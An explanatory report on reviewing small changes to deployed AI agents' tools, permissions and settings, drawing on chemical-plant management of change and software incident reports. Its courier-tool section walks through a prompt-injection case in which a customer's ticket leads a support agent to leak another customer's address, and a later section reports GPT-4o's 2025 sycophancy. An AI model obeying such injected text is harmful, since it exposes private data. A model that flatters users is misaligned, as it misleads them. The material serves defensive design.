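# Reviewing small changes to the tools, permissions and configurations of deployed AI agents

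## Small changes to a running agent, and hazards that arise only in combination

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act through tools as well as produce text. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents, write code and interview job applicants. Most organisations change an agent after building it, for example by adding a tool, giving a read-only tool write access, or editing a line of the agent's instructions. Most of these changes are harmless, but a few that would be harmless on their own become dangerous when combined with something the agent already has. Change review is meant to catch harmful changes before they go live. Its closest precedent is management of change, the procedure chemical plants use to assess modifications before making them.

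### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's loop in three steps. The model produces a plan for making progress on the task, the surrounding software turns that output into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The software can also pause the loop at a checkpoint until someone approves the next action.

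Take a shop that sells goods online and runs an agent at its help desk. This agent, the support agent, reads the tickets that customers write, looks up customer records and drafts replies. A member of staff reads each draft and sends it. The agent has seven parts:

- The model, which the shop rents from a vendor. It turns the text it receives into more text or into a request to use a tool.
- Instructions, the standing text that goes to the model with every ticket ("never promise a refund above £50"). Some come in an installable bundle with scripts, which developers call a skill.
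- Tools, the functions that the model can call. The support agent has three: one reads tickets, one looks up records, one saves a draft.
- Permissions, meaning what the agent's credentials and settings allow each tool to reach or alter. The look-up tool can read any customer's record and can change none.
- Memory, the notes that the software keeps for later use, for example that a customer prefers a phone call.
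- Approval gates, the points at which a person or a fixed rule must allow an action. Here there is one, the member of staff who sends the reply.
- Logging, the record of which tools ran, when, and with what inputs.

The model is the only part of an agent that comes from training. The rest is configuration, and someone at the organization running the agent can change any of it in an afternoon. The choice of model version is also part of the configuration, since moving to the vendor's next version may take one line in a settings file.

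Names for these parts vary. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer of software and settings around the model. In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the harness is only the instructions and guardrails, and tools and environment are separate parts. Anthropic lists the parts because behaviour depends on all of them together, so an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, and warn that a change to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. Most of the research they found rests on controlled evaluations, with less evidence from agents in sustained operation.

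### What people change, and how often

Small changes affect what an agent can do, how independently it acts, or both. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose its own steps without a person. Adding a tool enlarges the action-space, while taking a person out of the loop raises autonomy without changing the action-space.

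Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call any change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do "authority drift", and note that it can happen while the model, application code and list of software dependencies all look the same. They tested a drift detector on changes such as added tools, wider permissions, longer memory, disabled logging and missing approval gates. The table below covers these and some other kinds of change, each as it might happen to the support agent.

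| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can post order updates to a courier. |
| Wider permission | The look-up tool can edit customer records as well as read them. |
| Edited instruction | "Ask staff before offering a refund" becomes "offer a refund where it seems fair". |
| New skill | Staff install a bundle for warranty claims, with a script inside it. |
| New source of text | The agent starts to read attachments as well as the tickets themselves. |
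| Longer memory | Notes about a customer last for a year instead of ending with the ticket. |
| More autonomy | The agent may take 50 steps on a ticket before it has to stop, up from 10. |
| Weaker approval gate | Replies to "where is my parcel?" go out without a person reading them. |
| Less logging | To save storage, the software stops keeping the inputs to each tool. |
| New model version | The vendor retires the old version and the shop moves to the next one. |

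Such changes are frequent, at least where researchers can count them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) covers 84,200 skills on the code-hosting site GitHub and their 750,898 commits (saved edits), or about nine per skill. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites work by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues on 2,303 files of standing instructions for agents, which grow through frequent small additions, much like ordinary configuration files. Edits can affect safety as well as wording, since *From Registry to Repository* (2026) describes developers who take over someone else's skill and then adjust its permissions and the constraints on the agent's conduct. All three papers draw on code repositories, so they are a better guide to coding agents than to help-desk agents.

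In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) reconstructed the change history of Zara, a commercial agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. The history contains 27 dated groups of code changes between 26 March and 31 August 2026, and three releases in that period changed how the live agent behaved. The 12 April release introduced a new voice model and a large rewrite of the instructions. On 16 July, the firm moved to the next voice model, trimmed the instructions and changed how the service routes calls by region. The 29 July release added a reconnection timeout and a question tracker, among other things. The history is incomplete because the vendor can update a model without changing its name, and some of the firm's configuration is stored outside the repository from which the history comes.

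People other than engineers can also edit an agent. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) advises teams to store prompts outside the code and load them while the agent runs, so that policy staff or subject experts can change its behaviour without touching the application. An organisation that reviews only its software releases will miss these edits.

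### The courier tool

Customers keep asking the shop where their parcels are, so someone proposes a fourth tool for the support agent. The tool posts order updates to a courier's web address. The model fills in the order number and a short free-text note, such as "leave with a neighbour", and the courier shows the note on the parcel's tracking page.

Each tool is acceptable on its own. The ticket reader brings in text from strangers, as any help desk must, but can't do anything with it. The look-up tool reads private records but can't show them to an outsider. The draft tool passes its text to a member of staff. The courier tool sends short notes to a company that already has the shop's delivery addresses, and it can't access the customer database. An engineer who inspects the courier tool will find a secure connection, the right address and a valid credential, and have no reason to object.

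Suppose a man orders something cheap and writes a ticket about a late delivery. At the end, he adds that the delivery note for this order must contain the phone number and home address of another customer, whom he names. The model receives the shop's instructions and the man's ticket as a single run of text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models follow instructions in whatever content reaches them and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. So the model may well call the look-up tool for the other customer and then call the courier tool with the result in the note. The man then reads the note on his tracking page. No member of staff has seen it, because the approval gate covers replies and the courier tool does not send them.

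Before the change, the same ticket could only have put the private details into a draft. A person would then have had the chance to notice them before sending it, though a tired reviewer might have missed them.

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for such attacks, names three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent had access to private data and read text from strangers from the start, and the courier tool lets it send data out. If the model could fill in the web address as well as the note, the thief would not need a tracking page, because the agent could send the record directly to the thief's server.

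Willison lists more than a dozen products, among them Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT, against which researchers had reported this exploit by June 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The list is some evidence that the combination works against real systems, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it. Willison adds that vendors' fixes don't protect people who combine tools from different sources themselves, as the shop does. Later defences have not eliminated the risk either. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such injections and monitors traffic for attacks, but still says that its safeguards together are no guarantee.

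The leak through the tracking page is a combination hazard, a harm that becomes possible only when two or more components, each acceptable alone, are present together.

### Why inspecting the new part misses it

The engineer who approved the courier tool assessed it correctly but did not examine the full set of tools, which is where the hazard arises. Examining the courier tool more carefully would not help. There is also a formal proof that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole.

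Checking the new tool against each existing one is better, but it still misses this hazard. If the agent had only the courier tool and the ticket reader, a stranger could plant a false delivery note, which is a nuisance. If it had only the courier tool and the look-up tool, the model could put a private detail in a note by mistake, but no outsider could ask for it. A stranger can choose a record and collect it only when the agent has all three tools.

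The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. Adding one tool to an agent with *n* tools creates *n* new pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 new triples. For the support agent, which has three tools, that means three new pairs and three new triples, which a person can review quickly. For an agent with 20 tools, it means 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, or just over a million new combinations if we count groups of every size.

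Widening a tool's permission is easier to overlook than adding a tool, because it creates no new combinations. If one of an agent's 20 tools is allowed to write as well as read, the change affects what can happen in 19 existing pairs and 171 existing triples. Somebody may have approved all of them under the old permission.

These figures overstate the work because most groups of tools have nothing to do with each other, so a reviewer can dismiss them at a glance. They also understate it because one tool can contain a dangerous combination of capabilities by itself. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private data out. A reviewer who only counted tools would have counted it once. A reviewer has to consider combinations of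 capabilities, the kinds of action that the configuration makes possible. Instructions, memory and approval gates affect these as much as tools do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also take this view in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They state that security risks in agents often emerge from interactions between components rather than from isolated flaws, and that analysing each component separately is insufficient. This is the judgement of experienced defenders, who do not report what share of incidents begins this way.

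### Faults, combinations and missing safeguards

A reviewer has to distinguish harm that a change causes in combination from harm with two other sources, because each source requires a different inspection.

A component can itself be faulty or malicious. The courier tool might have a bug that sends updates to the wrong order, or it might be a malicious copy that someone has published under a name similar to the real one. The right remedy is to inspect the new component closely, which is a long-established practice in ordinary software security.

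Components that are safe on their own can create a hazard when combined, as they do with the tracking page. In such cases, the reviewer has to examine the whole configuration as it will be after the change.

A change can also remove a safeguard. Suppose the shop never adopts the courier tool but lets the agent send replies to simple tickets without approval. The man with the cheap order can now get the agent to email him another customer's address, which is the same leak even though the change adds no new tool to inspect. The reviewer has to work out what the approval step was preventing, and that depends on the tools that remain. The courier tool has a similar effect because it leaves the approval step in place but creates a way around it, so a reviewer could truthfully answer "no" to the checklist question "does this change remove an approval step?"

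Actual failures mix these sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that sorts tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. That is a fault in one part, but the damage spreads because the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions and is poorly separated from neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Either a flawless scheduling component or tighter permissions around a flawed one would have prevented the loss.

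### What a review has to decide

IMDA added advice on managing changes to the May 2026 version of its framework because small changes can cascade into larger effects as an agentic system becomes more complex. After reviewing such a change, the organisation allows it, allows it with conditions, or refuses it.

The courier tool is well suited to conditional approval. The shop could lock the web address and replace the free-text note with a choice of five set phrases, so that the note can't include anyone's home address. Or it could keep the free-text note and have a member of staff approve each post. If the courier insists on free text and the shop has nobody to read the notes, it is sensible to refuse the tool, although customers will still have to ask where their parcels are.

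To reach that decision and carry it out, the organisation works through these steps in order:

1. Record the change against the baseline, which is the last approved configuration.
2. Decide how much review the change needs.
3. Check the new configuration for forbidden combinations, the sets of capabilities that the organisation has decided no single agent may hold without further safeguards.
4. Search for hazards that are on no list.
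5. Test the changed agent.
6. Release it in stages, with a rollback to the previous configuration ready.
7. Watch what many approved changes add up to.

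## How industrial plants review modifications

*Building Process Safety Culture* (Center for Chemical Process Safety, 2005) points out that the chemical industry had no general practice of reviewing plant modifications in 1974. On 1 June that year, a temporary pipe failed at the Nypro works in Flixborough, in eastern England, and the explosion that followed killed 28 people. Engineers still study the accident fifty years later, partly because nobody who worked on the pipe thought they were doing anything dangerous.

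### Flixborough

The official account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that heard 173 witnesses. Nypro made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section of the works, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through a series of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so gravity moved the liquid along. Short pipes 28 inches wide joined the reactors. Each pipe had a bellows, a flexible corrugated section that absorbs the expansion of hot metal. If the pressure reached 11 kg/cm², relief valves would open and release gas to a flare.

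The changes began months before the accident. In late 1973, during a miners' overtime ban, operators switched off the stirrers in the reactors to save power. They noticed no loss of efficiency and left them off, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). At some stage Reactor 5 began to leak, and staff sprayed cooling water on it to dilute the escaping cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates from a treatment additive, and nitrates can crack steel under stress, which Nypro's managers did not know.

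The works engineer, the only qualified mechanical engineer on the site, left early in 1974. While Nypro looked for a successor, it asked the services engineer, whose background was electrical, to coordinate the department, and told the staff they could call on an engineer at another company if they had problems.

On the evening of 27 March, cyclohexane started to leak from Reactor 5 again. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long, and managers and engineers met and agreed to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart. The Court found that everyone there regarded the bypass as "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

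The area engineer at the meeting had serious doubts about restarting before anyone knew why Reactor 5 had cracked or whether the other five were cracking too. He also had to work out how to lift Reactor 5 out. The Court thought these two problems took up so much of his attention that he missed the problem in the pipe.

The largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that, as a straight pipe, it could withstand the pressure. But the bypass had to bend, so the fitters welded three lengths into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows. Pressure inside a pipe bent this way pushes on its ends along different lines, which tends to turn the pipe and force the bellows sideways, a load they are not built to take. The thrust was about 38 tonnes, but nobody calculated its effect, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody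 consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned explicitly against this arrangement unless the pipe was properly supported. The area engineer sketched some supports, but nobody built them. Four scaffold poles, put there to hold the pipe's weight during fitting, stayed under it, and nothing held it down.

The welding was good. With the bypass in place, staff filled the plant with nitrogen to about 4 kg/cm² and found a leak. They took the pipe out, re-welded it and put it back, then tested again at 4 and 9 kg/cm² and found no more leaks. These tests checked only for leaks. A strength test would have meant filling the pipe with water to a pressure above the relief valves' setting. The Court believed that a strength test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and so prevented the disaster.

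The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for about two months. One witness noticed that the pipe lifted slightly off its supports under pressure, but the pipe caused no problems.

The bypass was so dangerous because it could break before the relief valves opened. During start-up, at least one control-room technician used to let the pressure climb to about 9.2 kg/cm² before releasing the excess gas. This was harmless with the original equipment, because the valves would have opened long before anything broke. The table lists the Court's figures in order.

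| Pressure (kg/cm²) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure |
| 9.0 | Final leak test after the bypass was in place |
| 9.1 to 9.3 | Low probability that the bypass buckles and tears loose |
| 9.7 to 9.9 | Even chance that it does |
| 10.4 to 10.6 | High probability that it does |
| 11.0 | Relief valves open |

The lower figure in each range is for 160°C and the higher for 150°C, because a hotter bypass fails at a lower pressure. On 1 June the plant was starting up after a repair and was short of nitrogen, so the staff had reason to release as little gas as possible. Pressure reached about 9.2 in the morning, while the reactors were still fairly cool. The Court inferred that it probably reached a similar level in the afternoon, when the reactors were hotter. No record survives, because the explosion destroyed the control room and killed everyone in it.

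The relief valves were unchanged and still opened at 11, but they no longer protected the whole plant. Similarly, the courier tool leaves the shop's approval gate unchanged but creates a gap in what the gate protects.

Everyone at the inquiry agreed that the broken bypass released the cyclohexane for the main explosion, but they disagreed about what broke it. The Court settled on internal pressure, though it conceded that this was improbable at the likely pressures. John Cox, who advised Nypro, pointed to a 50-inch split in a nearby 8-inch pipe. He argued that this pipe had burst first and caused a small explosion that brought the bypass down. The Court replied that his account required a long series of unlikely events.

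The cause of the disaster remained in dispute. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have been the cause. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that Ralph King, an industrial chemist, suggested that water had mixed with hot cyclohexane and vaporised. Operations Engineer's *Flixborough revisited* covered a 2007 debate between Cox and the engineer Jim Venart at University College London. Venart thought that one bellows had torn first and that the bypass had failed without an outside trigger. In his computer simulations, the flow shook the pipe near its natural frequency, though SOE's *Flixborough revisited* notes that others have since disputed the simulations.

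A reviewer did not have to predict what would trigger the failure to see that the bypass pipe needed a calculation and proper supports. According to the Court, the pipe was close to buckling even at normal working pressure, so a small explosion beside it could have been enough to make it fail.

### What the American rule requires

US law has required management of change since 1992 at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The regulation is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), issued by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator. It covers, for example, most processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable liquid in one place. As of October 2025, the latest amendment OSHA listed was from February 2013.

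Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have written procedures for managing changes of any size to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facilities that affect the process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn gasket for a new one of the specified size and material needs no review. The Flixborough bypass would have needed one because it replaced a reactor with a bent 20-inch pipe.

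The exemption depends on having a specification to compare against. Another part of the regulation therefore requires the employer to keep written information about the plant, including diagrams of the pipes and instruments, the materials of construction, the design basis of the relief system, and the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow. If that information is incomplete, the exemption becomes too broad. For example, if the specification for a gasket gives its size but not its material, a gasket of that size would count as a replacement in kind even if it dissolved in cyclohexane.

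For every other change, the employer's procedures must address five matters before anyone makes it:

1. The technical basis for the change. Someone has to explain why the new design will work. For the bypass this would have meant a calculation for the bent pipe and its bellows as well as for a straight pipe.
2. Its impact on safety and health. This is where a reviewer could have asked whether the relief valves would still open before anything broke.
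3. Modifications to operating procedures. With the bypass in place, the technicians needed a lower limit on pressure during start-up, or a different relief setting.
4. The time period necessary for the change. A temporary pipe needs a date by which it will come out.
5. Authorisation requirements, meaning who has to approve the change. At Nypro, the engineer who would normally have advised on it had left.

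Before the changed part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects. Otherwise, operators may keep running the plant as they did before the change, as the control-room staff did at Flixborough. Nobody had told them that the plant could no longer take the same pressures. The Court cleared them of all blame, because careful operators could be expected to permit the pressures they had allowed.

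The employer must then update the plant information and operating procedures to match the change. These updates matter as much for the next change as for the current one, because an engineer using an outdated diagram would assess the next proposal against the plant's earlier design.

A further check, the pre-startup safety review, applies when a modification is significant enough to alter the written plant information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that:

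- the construction and equipment match the design specification;
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
- the modification has met the management-of-change requirements;
- every employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

The management-of-change review covers the proposed modification, and the pre-startup review covers what the fitters have built. At Flixborough, the area engineer's sketch showed supports that the installed pipe lacked, so even a brief inspection against the sketch would have found that they were missing.

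The rule is weaker for modified plants than for new ones. For a new plant, the pre-startup review must confirm that a team has carried out a process hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong. For a modified plant, it must confirm only that the employer met the requirements of paragraph (l), which does not specify a method for finding hazards. A company can therefore address the "impact of change on safety and health" on paper with a one-line answer.

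Whether a review catches a danger therefore depends a lot on who does it. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024), a process safety engineer at bp, is not sure that a formal review of the cooling water at Flixborough would have caught the danger. It would probably have taken both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes, because neither would have had reason to worry alone. Mundy is more confident about the missing supports, which he thinks a change reviewer or someone doing a risk assessment might well have noticed. He also wants reviewers to have some independence from the person proposing the change, and changes that leave more risk to be approved by managers of higher rank.

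Mundy would extend the procedure to changes in staff, which paragraph (l) does not mention. At Flixborough, the works engineer's departure altered no equipment, but it removed the person most likely to have stopped the bypass. Mundy concedes that companies still review staff changes inconsistently, since people can resign at any time and their competence is hard to measure.

### Temporary and emergency changes

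Paragraph (l) does not exempt temporary changes, even when a hose or spare pump will be gone in a week and hardly seems worth a form. According to Mundy, temporary equipment has caused many accidents since Flixborough. He gives as a prime example the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, which involved a modified cleaning plan and a temporary water hose.

A temporary change can also stay in place longer than reviewers assessed it for. They may accept a weak support for two weeks that they would refuse for a year, but once the equipment works, nobody has much reason to remove the support. Mundy recommends giving each temporary change a due date and having managers track how many are in place and how many are overdue. For permanent changes, he suggests counting those that still have unfinished paperwork or other tasks six months after they went into service.

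Emergency changes are harder to review. Paragraph (l) has no separate route for them, but plants run through nights and weekends, when few engineers are on site, and sometimes the written procedure can't be followed. The nitrogen shortage at Flixborough arose on a Saturday. Some companies therefore allow a shorter review for urgent changes and carry out a fuller one as soon as possible. Mundy thinks this is safe only if someone competent to judge the change is available whenever the plant is running, and if the shorter review keeps the core of the normal one. He also warns against making the ordinary procedure so slow that people avoid it. An emergency route makes it easier to avoid, because anyone in a hurry can call their change urgent.

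### Geismar and Milford Haven

A review procedure does not guarantee that anyone finds the hazard. The Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, was subject to the American rule, yet an explosion there on 13 June 2013 killed two employees. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to safety management failures over the previous 12 years (CSB, 2016).

The vessel that exploded was a reboiler, a type of heat exchanger. The plant had two, built in 1967 to run together. According to *CSB*, a summary of the investigation by the consultancy Aerossurance, Williams added block valves to the pipework in 2001 so that it could shut off the flow and isolate one reboiler at a time. This was a sensible aim, and the valves worked as intended.

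However, the reboiler relied on a pressure relief device on the other side of those valves, so closing them to take the reboiler out of service also cut it off from the device. During non-routine work, heat entered the reboiler while it was offline and isolated (CSB, *Williams Geismar Case Study*, 2016). The heat raised the pressure of the liquid propane mixture inside until the shell burst (Inspectioneering, *CSB Report Concludes PSM Deficiencies Led to the 2013 Explosion*, 2016). Another 167 people reported injuries.

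A reviewer had to consider the valves, the relief device and the heat source together, and ask whether the reboiler could ever be hot and shut off at the same time. Inspecting the valves more closely or testing the relief device would not have helped. Williams made rules about valve positions, but CHEManager's *CSB Cites Poor Safety for Williams Explosion* reports that the company failed to manage or review significant changes properly, and that both the valves and these rules introduced new hazards to the reboiler. The rules were a safeguard, but they were also a change, because the reboiler's protection now depended on people keeping the valves in the right position.

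IChemE warns that a single gate valve is a poor way to isolate a vessel, because it can leak or someone can open it by mistake, and a vessel that is supposed to be idle may then fill with liquid. It also says that a relief valve fitted directly to the equipment gives more robust protection than operating procedures and car seals, the tags that mark a valve as one to leave alone. A relief valve on the reboiler itself could have protected it even with the block valve wrongly closed.

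The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 are harder to blame on one change. Someone had altered the system that pumps liquid out of the flare drum, a vessel that collects liquid from waste gas before the gas reaches the flare. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failings that this modification was made without assessing its possible consequences. It also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, displays that gave no overview of the process, too many alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A review of the modification would have dealt with one of these failings, but it is less clear whether that would have prevented the explosion.

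Accident investigators can show that a review was missing or poor, and often what a better one could have found. But they don't count the bad modifications that reviewers stopped, or those that got through and happened not to cause harm. The three accidents are therefore good reason to review a modification together with the equipment around it, but we can't tell from them how often management of change works.

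### What carries over to agents

Most of the procedure transfers easily. The shop can consider the same five matters for its courier tool. The technical basis is why the agent needs to post updates and why it needs free text to do so. The impact on safety includes what the tool makes possible in combination with the ticket reader and the customer look-up. The shop may need a new written procedure for handling complaints about strange notes on the tracking page. A trial over the Christmas season needs an end date. Someone other than the engineer who built the tool should approve it. The staff who read the agent's drafts also need to know about the change, because otherwise they may assume that they still see everything the agent writes before it leaves the shop.

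IChemE's preference for a relief valve over a procedure also applies here. Restricting the note to set phrases is closer to a relief valve than adding "never put personal details in a delivery note" to the agent's instructions, because the restriction works whatever the model does. The model would probably follow the instruction most of the time, which makes it more like a car seal.

Temporary changes are easier to control in software than in a plant, where someone has to remember to remove a temporary pipe. If an engineer gives the agent write access for a weekend to clean up old records, the credential can expire automatically on Monday morning. Urgent changes are easier to handle when they switch something off, since that usually makes the agent safer straight away. If an urgent change gives the agent more freedom, such as dropping the approval gate to clear a backlog of tickets, someone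 competent still needs to review it first.

Replacement in kind is harder to apply to agents. Renewing an expired password with exactly the same permissions is comparable to fitting the new gasket. Moving to the vendor's next model is not, even if the vendor calls it a direct replacement, because nobody has a design specification of the old model's behaviour to check the new one against. The vendor may also update a model without changing its name, as was possible with the interview agent Zara, so the shop may be running a different agent without having replaced anything.

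The larger differences arise because plant reviewers can work from a diagram that shows which two places each pipe connects. The Geismar reviewers could have traced the line from the reboiler to the relief device and counted the valves between them. A diagram of the support agent would show three tools, each connected to the model but not to each other, and the courier tool would add one more line. But the model can take text from any tool and pass it to any other, so that one line opens a route to the courier tool from everything the agent can read.

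Physical limits also help plant reviewers. If a pipe holds water at a pressure above the relief valves' setting, an engineer has good reason to trust it at lower pressures, so one test covers a range of conditions. Heat, corrosion and vibration complicate this, as Flixborough's two months of trouble-free running before the explosion suggest. An agent's inputs have no comparable scale, so an agent that refuses the most devious ticket a tester can write may still act on a cruder one with different wording.

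A reviewer can go through a plant's written start-up and shutdown steps one at a time, but an agent chooses its own sequence of actions for each ticket and may choose one that nobody has seen before. Plant operators improvise too. The technicians at Flixborough had different habits for releasing gas during start-up, and one of those habits took the pressure close to the bypass's limit. Still, they had only a few valves to choose from and a trained sense of what each one did.

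They also had no adversary. The bypass lasted two months because the wrong combination of heat and pressure took that long to occur. But someone who wants another customer's address can write to the help desk on the day the courier tool goes live, and send a second ticket if the first fails.

The shop has a considerable advantage over Nypro, because it can copy its agent before the change, fill the copy with invented customers, and attack it for as long as it likes without harming anyone. Investigators built test copies of Nypro's bypass only after the explosion, to find out when it would buckle.

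## Failures that followed small changes to software and AI systems

Software companies often publish a report after a serious failure. These reports are agent operators' closest equivalent to the process industries' accident inquiries, but their findings warrant more caution than a court's because the company that made the mistake writes them. Between 2024 and 2026, four companies described eight cases in which a small change or a wrong setting caused problems. In five of the eight, the change had passed the company's own review.

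### Faults that earlier tests never reached

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company releases new versions of Falcon and, between releases, sends out small files of patterns for the program to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went through automated and manual tests, then were released to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files counted as configuration data. A program called the Content Validator checked them, and they went into production without a staged release.

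In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its security software that could recognise attacks on named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file listed 21 inputs for this feature, but the program's code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program did not need to read the missing value. The feature passed a stress test on 5 March, and the four sets of patterns released for it in March and April worked as expected.

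On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more sets, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved the file because it checked it against the definitions, which specified 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Recovery took much longer, and CrowdStrike did not report that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online until 29 July.

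CrowdStrike said it had trusted the update because of the March stress test, the validator, and earlier successful releases. None of these had made the program read a 21st value. The Flixborough bypass also ran without trouble until conditions arose that broke it.

The CrowdStrike crash does not count as a combination hazard, although CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of issues and several things did have to go wrong. The program had a defect of its own, because it read from a list without checking the list's length. No pattern file should be able to crash a program that makes this check. CrowdStrike added the check six days after the crash.

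Anthropic made a less costly mistake of the same sort in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper, and discard it after a period of inactivity. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change Anthropic made on 26 March 2026 for users who return to a session after more than an hour. The cache would be gone by then, so the software was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, and then continue as normal.

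A bug dropped Claude's reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current step. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also kept making the cached copy useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

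The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the neighbouring repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic concluded that its automated reviewer should see more of the surrounding code, which seems sensible. However, a single trial on code it already knew was faulty can't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

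### Changes that did harm together

Of the eight cases, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, most clearly involved a combination of small changes. The version that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. This update combined adjustments for user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

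In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

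For example, suppose the primary signal has a weight of 60 out of a total of 100. If engineers add a new signal with a weight of 20, the primary signal's share falls from 60% to 50%, even though its weight is still 60.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It approved the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

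The company monitored early use and user reports over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers edited the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI first attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted by the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, its early assessment was that a combination of changes was responsible, each of which "may have played a part". OpenAI does not report testing this directly by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, so the case for a combination rests mostly on the judgement of engineers who knew the system well.

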